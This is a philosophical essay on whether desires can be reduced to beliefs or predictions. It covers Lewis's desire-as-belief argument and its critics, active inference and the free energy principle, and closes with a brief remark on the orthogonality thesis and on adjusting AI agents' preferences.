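In *Doing What Is Best*, Piller (2000) suspects that the proof is too powerful. Piller argues that nothing in it depends on what "good" means, so it should also rule out a rational link between wanting to do something and believing that it maximises one's own expected utility. Decision theory itself seems to need that link.

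Hájek and Pettit locate the problem in Lewis's assumption that "A is good" expresses the same proposition throughout. They suggest that the proposition it expresses may depend on the agent's state of mind, as the meaning of "I" depends on the speaker. When no email arrived, "the purchase is good" would express a different proposition, one with a probability of 1/2, and the equation would still hold. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. For almost any degree of desire between 0 and 1, we can find a proposition with an equal probability, such as that a suitably biased coin will land heads. That match wouldn't make the desire a belief about what is good.

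Hájek and Pettit answer that some theories of ethics already make goodness depend on the speaker. In one, "A is good" means "I approve of A". The drawback is that two people who seem to disagree about what is good would only be reporting their own attitudes. Hájek and Pettit think such people can still argue usefully if they assume they are alike, because a difference in attitude would then indicate that somebody has made a mistake. However, a Humean can accept beliefs of this kind, because a belief that I approve of something is about my attitude and can be true only if I have that attitude.

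Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance. In an earlier draft, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), they explain that desirability in Jeffrey's theory usually measures how welcome news would be, compared with what the agent already expects. Suppose coffee is worth 10 and no coffee is worth 0. News that there is coffee is worth 5 to an agent that thought it 50% likely, 1 to an agent that thought it 90% likely, and 0 to an agent that was certain. They compare this with Socrates' claim in Plato's *Symposium* that nobody desires what they already have.

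Lewis defended invariance by arguing that a complete description of a world includes what is good there, so our opinions about goodness can't affect how we value that world. He gave the example of a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly. He valued that world highly, but considered it extremely improbable. Bradley and Stefánsson object that this argument depends on descriptions that include claims about their own goodness, which a supporter of the thesis doesn't have to accept.

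If we measure desire by the value of news, the thesis implies that the employee should become less confident that a good purchase is good as the purchase becomes more certain. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the numbers change but the ranking of worlds does not. This is true, but it means that step 1 fails only because of where we set the scale's zero point. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, holds the value of each complete outcome fixed, and on that scale step 1 follows. Defenders of the thesis then have to explain why a belief about goodness should follow a scale on which desire weakens as its object becomes more certain.

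Bradley and Stefánsson also reject the simple thesis, for a different reason. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob have fallen overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one, but no probability can be twice a number close to 1. The equation wrongly equates how likely something is to be good with how good it would be.

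Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this by equating desire with expected goodness, and argues that both Humeans and their opponents should accept this version. Bradley and Stefánsson show that it is consistent with decision theory if the content of claims about value can vary, an idea similar to Hájek and Pettit's proposal. *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* shows that, except in trivial cases, the expected-goodness version also conflicts with three other reasonable conditions.

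Another reply changes the equation. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed

V(A) = P(A is good | A)

In the coffee machine example, this stays at 1/2 both when no email arrives and when the employee learns of the purchase. According to *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* (Campbell, 2017), Lewis answered that Price's equation amounts to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. The equation is consistent, but it requires all rational agents with the same beliefs to have the same desires, and Lewis wanted to test a more moderate view.

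Campbell argues that the original thesis already implies an equation of this form. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially good for H to be true and trivially not good for it to be false, so the thesis gives V(H) = 1 and V(not H) = 0. Jeffrey's theory then implies that V(A) = P(H | A). On this view, the probability that A is good is already conditional on A, so learning A can't change it, and Lewis's table begs the question by treating "A is good" as a separate proposition. But the probability of an ordinary proposition with the values in the table does rise to 2/3 when no email arrives, so "A is good" can't behave like an ordinary proposition. Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way. Campbell acknowledges the difficulty but considers those results controversial.

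Campbell lets H differ between agents so that they don't all have to have the same desires. Two agents could then agree about every probability and still want different things, because each measures outcomes against a different H. A Humean will say that having one H instead of another is a desire, since the agents' beliefs don't differ.

Bradley and List keep both the original equation and invariance, but limit what agents can learn. They separate facts about the world from facts about value and make the two probabilistically independent. Learning only facts about the world then never changes the probability that a purchase is good. The manager's silence would break this independence because it gives information about both, but Bradley and List consider invariance implausible in such cases anyway. Williams also suspects that an agent could not coherently learn some propositions. The drawback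 of this limit is that agents can't use ordinary evidence that combines facts with values, such as a trusted friend's remark that "either you've already seen the film or you should".

*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* proposes avoiding Lewis's result by using causal decision theory, in which an agent evaluates A by what would happen if it brought A about, not by what A is evidence for. Step 1 of Lewis's proof then no longer follows. But Williams shows that a similar contradiction arises under several standard formulations of causal decision theory, for example when the agent knows the objective chances. Williams thinks the formulation that avoids the contradiction has other problems.

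### Replacing "A is good" with "A will happen"

Active inference connects the desire for coffee with the expectation that there will be coffee, not with the belief that coffee is good. Lewis's theorem doesn't refute this directly, but a similar, shorter argument applies. If V(A) = P(A), then step 3 becomes P(A | A) = P(A). Since P(A | A) is always 1, the agent would have to be certain of every proposition it considers possible, including pairs that contradict each other.

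Supporters of the prediction view would presumably give up invariance and let the desire grow with the expectation. The exponential encoding suggests a formula, because it makes a utility u(x) equal to log q(x) plus a constant, where q is the preference distribution. The simplest way to make desires into expectations is to use the agent's own forecast p in place of q:

V(x) = log p(x)

This can apply only to complete outcomes. Otherwise "coffee or a power cut" would be more desirable than coffee, because it is more probable.

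The coffee drinker gave the tin an 80% chance of containing coffee, then lowered this to 31% when the tin looked empty from the doorway. Under the log formula, this change lowers the desirability of a full tin from −0.22 to −1.18 and raises that of an empty tin from −1.61 to −0.37. Seeing that the tin is probably empty therefore makes the agent switch from preferring a full tin to preferring an empty one.

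If the agent looks inside and becomes certain that the tin is empty, the empty tin has a desirability of log 1 = 0, the highest possible value. In Jeffrey's theory, too, anything the agent is certain of has the same value as a trivial truth, but that value lies between those of good and bad news rather than at the top of the scale.

We might hope that the formula would still rank plans sensibly. If the agent scores each plan using its forecast for that plan, the score is

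Σ p(o | plan) × log p(o | plan)

This is the negative of the forecast's entropy, so the agent always prefers the most predictable plan, as in the dark-room problem. Going to a café that never has coffee scores 0, while going to the kitchen with an 80% chance of coffee scores −0.50.

The agent could instead score plans using its overall forecast, averaged over everything it might do. Suppose a traveller in a desert thinks there is a 90% chance of finding no water. A plan that is certain to find none scores log 0.9 = −0.11, and one that is certain to find water scores log 0.1 = −2.30. The traveller would choose the plan that finds no water because that is the outcome they expect. A single forecast always ranks probable outcomes above improbable ones, so it can't represent an agent that accurately expects something bad and tries to prevent it.

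### Adding a preference distribution or a success variable

Using separate distributions for forecasts and preferences solves the problem, as it did for the agent that preferred red and expected blue. If the traveller keeps its 10% forecast for water but scores plans using a preference distribution that gives water 90%, the scores reverse and the traveller goes to the well.

An observation of success that the designer stipulates, as in control as inference, solves it with a single distribution that covers one extra variable. In Cooper's version, P(success | A) is the expected utility of A on a scale from 0 to 1, so

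V(A) = P(success | A)

This has the same form as Price's equation, and it survives Lewis's argument for the same reason. For the coffee drinker, P(success | kitchen) is 0.8, and learning that it has gone to the kitchen leaves this at 0.8. The agent can also be certain that it won't get coffee while P(success | coffee) stays at 1, provided that the designer specifies this number separately. (The usual formula for conditional probability would give 0/0.)

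A conditional probability can therefore serve the same mathematical function as a desire. But the success variable plays the same role as Campbell's H, which can differ between agents with the same beliefs about the world.

### Can precision do the same work?

Supporters of early active inference would object that the log formula leaves out precision. They hold that a prediction works as a goal when it is precise enough to resist contrary evidence. The traveller keeps predicting that it will have water, so it looks for some.

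If precision only measures how sure the agent is, this doesn't help. Strong evidence of a coming drought would give the traveller a precise prediction of thirst, which would drive the traveller towards thirst. If precision measures how strongly a prediction drives action, it can vary separately from how well the evidence supports the prediction. The agent then has one set of numbers for what is likely and another for what to pursue, as the Humean claims.

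A prediction that resists evidence also has to fit the agent's other beliefs. Suppose an animal in a famine thinks there is a 20% chance of food nearby. It expects its glucose to be normal with probability 0.9 if there is food and 0.1 if there isn't, so a coherent forecast for normal glucose is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

If the agent keeps predicting normal glucose with probability 0.9 and doesn't change its beliefs about how food affects its glucose, it can stay coherent only if it becomes certain that food is nearby. It could instead stop believing that its glucose depends on food, but then it would have no reason to look for any.

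A defender could say that the prediction should raise the animal's probability of foraging without changing its beliefs about food, but this works only as far as foraging can succeed. If even the best plan gives a 0.4 probability of normal glucose, no coherent forecast based on accurate beliefs can reach 0.9. To keep its beliefs accurate, the animal has to stop the stubborn prediction from affecting them, and the prediction then no longer belongs to the same distribution as the forecast. A single distribution therefore doesn't work for goals that the agent will probably fail to achieve.

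### Any values with any credences

In *Desire as belief II* (1996), Lewis reads Hume as saying that our actions "serve our values according to our credences", where a credence is a degree of belief. Junker and colleagues quote a stronger remark from the same paper, "Any values can go with any credences". Klein's argument about how agents learn what to value builds on this idea.

Lewis's remark is about what rationality permits, so it allows for people whose hopes influence their forecasts. It can't apply to every kind of value, because the desirability of going to the kitchen depends on what the agent believes is in the tin. Bradley and List explain that beliefs affect the desirability of anything that could come true in several ways but, on the standard view, not the desirability of a completely specific outcome. Lewis's remark is plausible for these outcomes. The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation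 doesn't refute the remark, because the rotation shows only that we may be unable to work out an agent's values and credences from its choices.

The log formula is at the opposite extreme, since each set of credences allows only one set of values. Early active inference comes closest to this extreme, because the mountain-car agent's goal was part of its model of the hill.

Lewis's remark may still be too strong. Someone who believes that all their reasons favour leaving a burning building, but has no desire to leave, seems irrational. Piller argues that even Humeans must accept that beliefs about one's reasons motivate a rational person. A Humean can agree, as Smith does, that certain beliefs rationally require certain desires, and still hold that beliefs and desires are distinct states.

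A Humean can reject the log formula with only the weaker claim that the probability of an outcome doesn't determine its desirability, which is very hard to deny. A patient who is certain that an illness will kill her can rationally want to live, but the log formula implies that she most wants to die.

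## Arguments that the distinction disappears, and the replies

Some arguments for removing desires don't depend on any particular formula for turning them into expectations. One is that a theory with only predictions is simpler than one that also has desires. Another appeals to the free energy principle, according to which everything that persists behaves as if it were minimising its free energy.

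### The parsimony argument

Friston's 2019 chapter "Beyond the Desert Landscape" describes one theory absorbing motor control, expected utility theory and other subjects. As it does so, in a phrase that Yon and colleagues quote, "the landscape of explanations becomes progressively deserted". The desert contains predictions but no separate goals, drives or rewards. We can set out the argument in four steps:

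1. Minimising free energy explains both perception and action.
2. A theory with only predictions therefore explains as much as a theory that also has desires.
3. If two theories explain the same things, we should prefer the one with fewer kinds of state.
4. So we should do without desires.

The forum post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), by Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who writes about the brain, disputes the first step. Byrnes accepts that one equation can cover both changing a prediction to fit the world and changing the world to fit a prediction, but argues that the brain needs a different algorithm for each. When a prediction fails, the observation shows what the right prediction was. A coffee drinker who expected a full tin and sees an empty one knows what they should have predicted. But if they walk to the kitchen and get no coffee, they don't learn what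 they should have done instead, because the café might have been closed too. On this view, the brain can correct its predictions by supervised learning, which uses known right answers, but needs reinforcement learning, which works without them, to learn which actions work.

A supporter of the argument can reply that an agent with a good world model doesn't have to learn its actions by trial and error. It can learn from failed predictions where each action leads, then work out a plan. That is a fair answer to the point about learning, and models that use expected free energy work roughly this way. However, observations only correct the agent's forecasts of where plans lead, and it still needs something else to rank the results.

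Yon and colleagues challenge the second step. A prediction precise enough to drive action leaves little weight for the senses. In the arm-raising example, their weight was 0.1, so if a knock lowered the hand by 0.2, the agent's estimate of its height would fall by only 0.02. Yet people reaching for something can notice an unexpected disturbance and correct for it before they finish.

A supporter could say that only the felt position of the hand loses precision, while vision stays accurate. Yon and colleagues already allow that some levels of the brain may not separate beliefs from desires. But the agent would still have an accurate visual estimate of where its hand is, which works as a belief, and a stubborn prediction of where it will be, which works as a desire.

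Yon and colleagues also give two examples from psychiatry. People with a drug addiction can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel strongly compelled to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. A supporter might explain the addiction by two predictions with different contents, "I will take the drug" and "I won't enjoy it". That works for somebody who is about to take the drug, but a patient on a locked ward may crave it while knowing that none is available. The patient then expects almost no chance of taking the drug, so the craving would have to be a separate prediction that this knowledge doesn't affect.

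Byrnes points out that people can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it, and considers this incompatible with the foundations of active inference. The objection works against the early models but not the later ones, in which an agent can prefer red and expect blue. However, the later models explain more only by giving up the simplicity that the argument against the distinction relied on.

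The third step is reasonable, but it is unclear whether the theory is simpler in the relevant way. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston notes that the log evidence for a model equals its accuracy minus its complexity. By that standard, a simpler model is better only if it fits the data nearly as well. Writing utilities as a preference distribution doesn't reduce complexity. The coffee drinker had three utilities, but adding the same amount to each would change nothing, so only two numbers matter. The preference distribution also has only two free numbers, because its three probabilities must sum to one.

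Supporters can answer that the benefit is unification, since the same mathematics applies to brains, bacteria and birch trees. Yon and colleagues agree that this is useful to scientists who want continuity between human behaviour and the rest of nature, but think it may reduce explanatory power. Byrnes doubts that unification helps us understand people, because the interesting questions about human brains, such as how curiosity or self-reflection works, have no close counterpart in bacteria.

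### The success of reward-based models

In the subtitle of his 2017 chapter, *Social motivation in computational neuroscience*, the philosopher Matteo Colombo states that if brains are prediction machines, the Humean theory is false. Given this conditional, someone convinced that the brain only predicts should reject the Humean theory, and someone with good evidence for the Humean theory should deny that the brain only predicts.

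Junker and colleagues cite Colombo in support of the Humean theory. Reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory both need values as well as probabilities, so their success in explaining behaviour gives the theory some empirical support.

One could object that active inference would have been just as successful, because a designer can rewrite the utilities as a preference distribution and pick a rule for choosing plans that leaves the probability of every choice unchanged.

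This is correct, but the translated model still has a separate value term, so the data support that feature of both models. The data count against a theory only if it can't reproduce the same choices, as when a single forecast must also serve as the goal. The success of reward-based models is therefore a reason to keep a value term, but not to call it a reward instead of a prior. Even that support is limited, because an agent's choices alone don't determine the boundary between its beliefs and its desires.

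### The free energy principle as a truth about everything that persists

Supporters of predictive processing distinguish two routes to the theory. The "low road" starts from the idea that the brain makes inferences about the causes of its sensations, and adds whatever the evidence requires. The "high road" starts from what any system must be like to last. According to Friston's 2019 chapter, which Junker and colleagues quote, any system that lasts "will appear to model and predict its exchange with the environment".

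The high road begins with a boundary, called a Markov blanket, between a system's internal states and the external states around it. In an animal, the senses and muscles roughly form this boundary. If we know the state of the boundary, learning about the inside gives us no further information about the outside:

P(internal, external | boundary) = P(internal | boundary) × P(external | boundary)

A system can keep such a boundary only by staying within a limited range of unsurprising states, so it looks as if it were making its predictions come true. The argument against desires continues from there:

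1. Every system that persists minimises free energy.
2. Whatever minimises free energy works by prediction alone, without separate goals or rewards.
3. People persist.
4. So people have no desires distinct from their predictions.

Byrnes calls the free energy principle an "unfalsifiable tautology" and adds that its proponents agree. It can still be true and even useful, since every proven theorem follows from its axioms, and physicists find some theorems indispensable, such as Emmy Noether's result connecting symmetries with conservation laws. But Byrnes argues that the free energy principle doesn't help in this way. For example, we can describe a thermostat and its heater as "predicting" a constant temperature, but Byrnes doubts that this description would help anyone work out what happens when two thermostats share a heater.

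Suppose the two thermostats are set to 18 and 20 degrees in a cold house. If the heater runs only when the room is colder than both settings, the room stays at about 18 degrees. If it runs when the room is colder than either setting, the room stays at about 20. We can see this easily by thinking about feedback, but we would have to work out what the combined system does before we could say what it "predicts".

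*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) argues that none of these criticisms is both valid and strong. It still considers active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency, for other reasons, and compares it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful. The question of usefulness doesn't settle whether the distinction disappears, because a true claim can serve as a premise even if it is useless.

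The second premise is the weak one, as another of Byrnes's examples shows. In it, a lizard's brain runs an ordinary reinforcement-learning program. Its reward is the outside temperature when it feels cold and the negative of that temperature when it feels hot. The lizard moves between sun and shade, which keeps its body at around 35 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. An observer could fit a normal distribution to these body temperatures and calculate that 38 degrees has 4.5 nats more surprise than 35. The observer could then correctly report that the lizard acts to keep its surprise low, although its program still contains a reward function.

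A defender could reply that a system minimises free energy only if it has a mechanism that does so. The lizard has no such mechanism, yet it persists, so it would be a counterexample to the first premise. The argument needs one meaning of "minimises free energy" that makes both premises true. If it means only that the system behaves as if it minimised free energy, the first premise is plausible, but the system can still have rewards. The stronger meaning, which requires a mechanism, may exclude rewards, but it makes the first premise a claim about mechanisms that biologists would have to investigate species by species.

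Junker and colleagues distinguish the same two readings and point out that the mechanisms could be very different in rocks, oil drops and people. Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, argues that we should treat the models in this literature as scientists' instruments, distinct from models that organisms themselves might use. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reject the accusation that users of the principle confuse their map with the territory. The objection to the second premise doesn't depend on that accusation, because even a perfectly accurate model can leave out the reward function.

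Some supporters of active inference make a similar distinction. *The two conceptions of active inference* says that if one accepts active inference as a physical theory, people obviously conform to it, because they are agents. Whether the brain uses active inference as its architecture is a separate question, and the answer is far from obvious. Only the claim about architecture could show that people lack desires, but architectures that rank plans by expected free energy contain preferences. The free energy principle doesn't require those architectures, because it concerns variational free energy, not expected free energy.

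A defender might finally say that the lizard's reward function is itself an implicit prediction of 35 degrees. Byrnes contrasts this use of "prediction" with a weather-forecasting computer, which produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one. If the computer forecasts 20 degrees and the day reaches only 10, the forecast was wrong. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps that setting all winter even if the heater is broken, and nobody would call the setting inaccurate. If settings like this count as implicit predictions, people could have only predictions and still have desires.

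### Beliefs in the mathematics and desires in psychology

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, accept that the mathematics of active inference has no term for desire and represents everything as a Bayesian belief. But they argue that some of these beliefs encode desires at the psychological level, including what the agent wants and how much, so the models are compatible with folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe, want and intend. Their argument covers only models of decisions. Models of motor control, such as a model of raising an arm, need not contain desires.

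They illustrate this with simulated agents that leave a dark room for different reasons. In a simple version, suppose one agent knows there is food outside and none in the room, and its preferences are 0.9 for food and 0.1 for no food. It leaves with probability 0.9. A second agent has no preference between seeing darkness, a garden or a street, but it doesn't know whether the door opens onto the garden or the street. It would find out by leaving, for an information gain of log 2, so it leaves with probability 2/3.

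In everyday terms, the first agent is hungry and the second is curious. If somebody told the curious agent that the garden was outside, its probability of leaving would fall to 50%, while the hungry agent's would stay at 90%. Doubling the precision of the hungry agent's plans would raise its probability of leaving to 99%, which we could call a stronger desire. Smith and colleagues think active inference can make folk psychology more exact in this way.

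A Humean can accept all of this except calling the states that rank outcomes "beliefs", and supporters of the theory often say the word is harmless. In *I don't get it, what does FEP/Active Inference give you for understanding the DishBrain experiment?*, a discussion of the neurons that played Pong, a defender calls "belief" a purely technical term. If so, the claim that desires are beliefs is only about notation.

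In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) go further than Smith and colleagues and write that active inference "explicitly preserves" the classical structure of belief and desire. Friston is one of the seven authors, although his 2019 chapter considered, and perhaps welcomed, an account without desires. For models that use expected free energy, then, the middle position also amounts to relabelling. It agrees with the Humean view about which states the agent has, and differs in its kinder tone and its respect for the mathematics.

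Philosophers often treat folk psychology as a theory about states inside the head, each consisting of an attitude to a proposition. In *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, Dewhurst (2017) argues that predictive processing conflicts with that theory, partly because a single kind of prediction both describes the world and drives action. Predictions are also matters of degree, and many concern details, such as edges and gradients of light, that everyday speech has no words for.

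But folk psychology also includes predicting behaviour, telling stories about people and holding them to norms. In Dewhurst's example, a colleague walks empty-handed towards the office fridge. If we know that she has put chocolate there and wants a snack, we can predict that she will eat some. If we also know that she is kind, we can predict that she will offer to share it. These predictions work whatever is happening in her neurons. Dewhurst concludes that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour, but that we shouldn't look for them inside people's heads. On this view, scientists should revise their terms, perhaps by inventing a new word for predictions that also drive action, while everyone else can keep talking about beliefs and desires.

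This is a third view, because it keeps beliefs and desires but moves them to a different level. It also means that everyday explanations would stand whatever neuroscientists discover. However, it doesn't show that the brain lacks separate states for the two roles. Dewhurst was discussing the theories of Clark and the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, in which one kind of prediction fills both roles. The conflict is much weaker for models with a separate preference distribution. The Humean theory also doesn't have to be about sentences in the head. Yon and colleagues, for example, count unconscious activity in sensory systems as belief-like if it tracks what is probable, and activity in reward systems as desire-like if it tracks what is valuable.

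Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, calls the dichotomy between belief and desire unnecessary and defines desire as a belief about feeling. The top level of Krupnik's hierarchy is "raw desire", a conscious expectation of feeling better. Below it is "affective charge", a signal that tracks changes in how well the agent reduces its prediction errors. A rising charge makes the agent more confident in its plans, and so more likely to act on them. On this view, wanting a piece of candy is fundamentally about feeling better rather than about the candy.

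Krupnik's proposal helps explain why wanting usually feels like something, and why an agent might hold back before acting. A bacterium responds to chemicals automatically, whereas a hungry person who finds the fridge empty can go to the shop or wait for lunch. But the person who waits expects to feel hungrier for the next two hours. Because Krupnik equates desiring with predicting at this level, the account implies that the person desires to feel worse for a while. It is more natural to say they put up with the hunger because they want something else. Krupnik also accepts that, on this view, people with a disorder such as depression subjectively desire the disorder despite the suffering.

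That consequence is hard to believe. A depressed person can be sure that tomorrow will be as bad as today and still desperately want it to be better. Krupnik could answer that the wish is a higher-level expectation that the forecast hasn't changed. However, Krupnik also calls raw desire a "meta-preference", and a preference that persists despite a confident forecast that it won't be satisfied is what a Humean means by a desire. The proposal is therefore closer to a version of the view that desires are expectations than to a compromise, and it faces the same problem as the other versions.

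### Intelligence and final goals

Many writers on AI hold that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. Models with a separate goal term seem to support it. Wilson and colleagues use a simple maze in which an agent can look for a cue before going left or right, towards either cheese or an electric shock. If a designer swapped the preferences for cheese and shock, the agent would check the cue and find the shock just as well as it had found the cheese.

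This shows that we can write down an agent with the same knowledge and the opposite goal, although a designer can only give an agent preferences over outcomes that its model can represent. But training may not produce a system whose goal somebody can replace. The mountain-car agent had no separate goal term, so changing its destination would have meant changing its model of the hill. When engineers train a language model with rewards, the same weights hold its knowledge and its tendencies, so training that changes one can damage the other.

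The difference matters for control. Wilson and colleagues argue that as agents explore more to resolve uncertainty, effective control will increasingly mean adjusting their preferences rather than constraining them from outside. Adjusting preferences is straightforward if they are a list that an engineer can edit. With a trained network, the engineer would have to change the goal and check that the system still forecasts the world as accurately as before.
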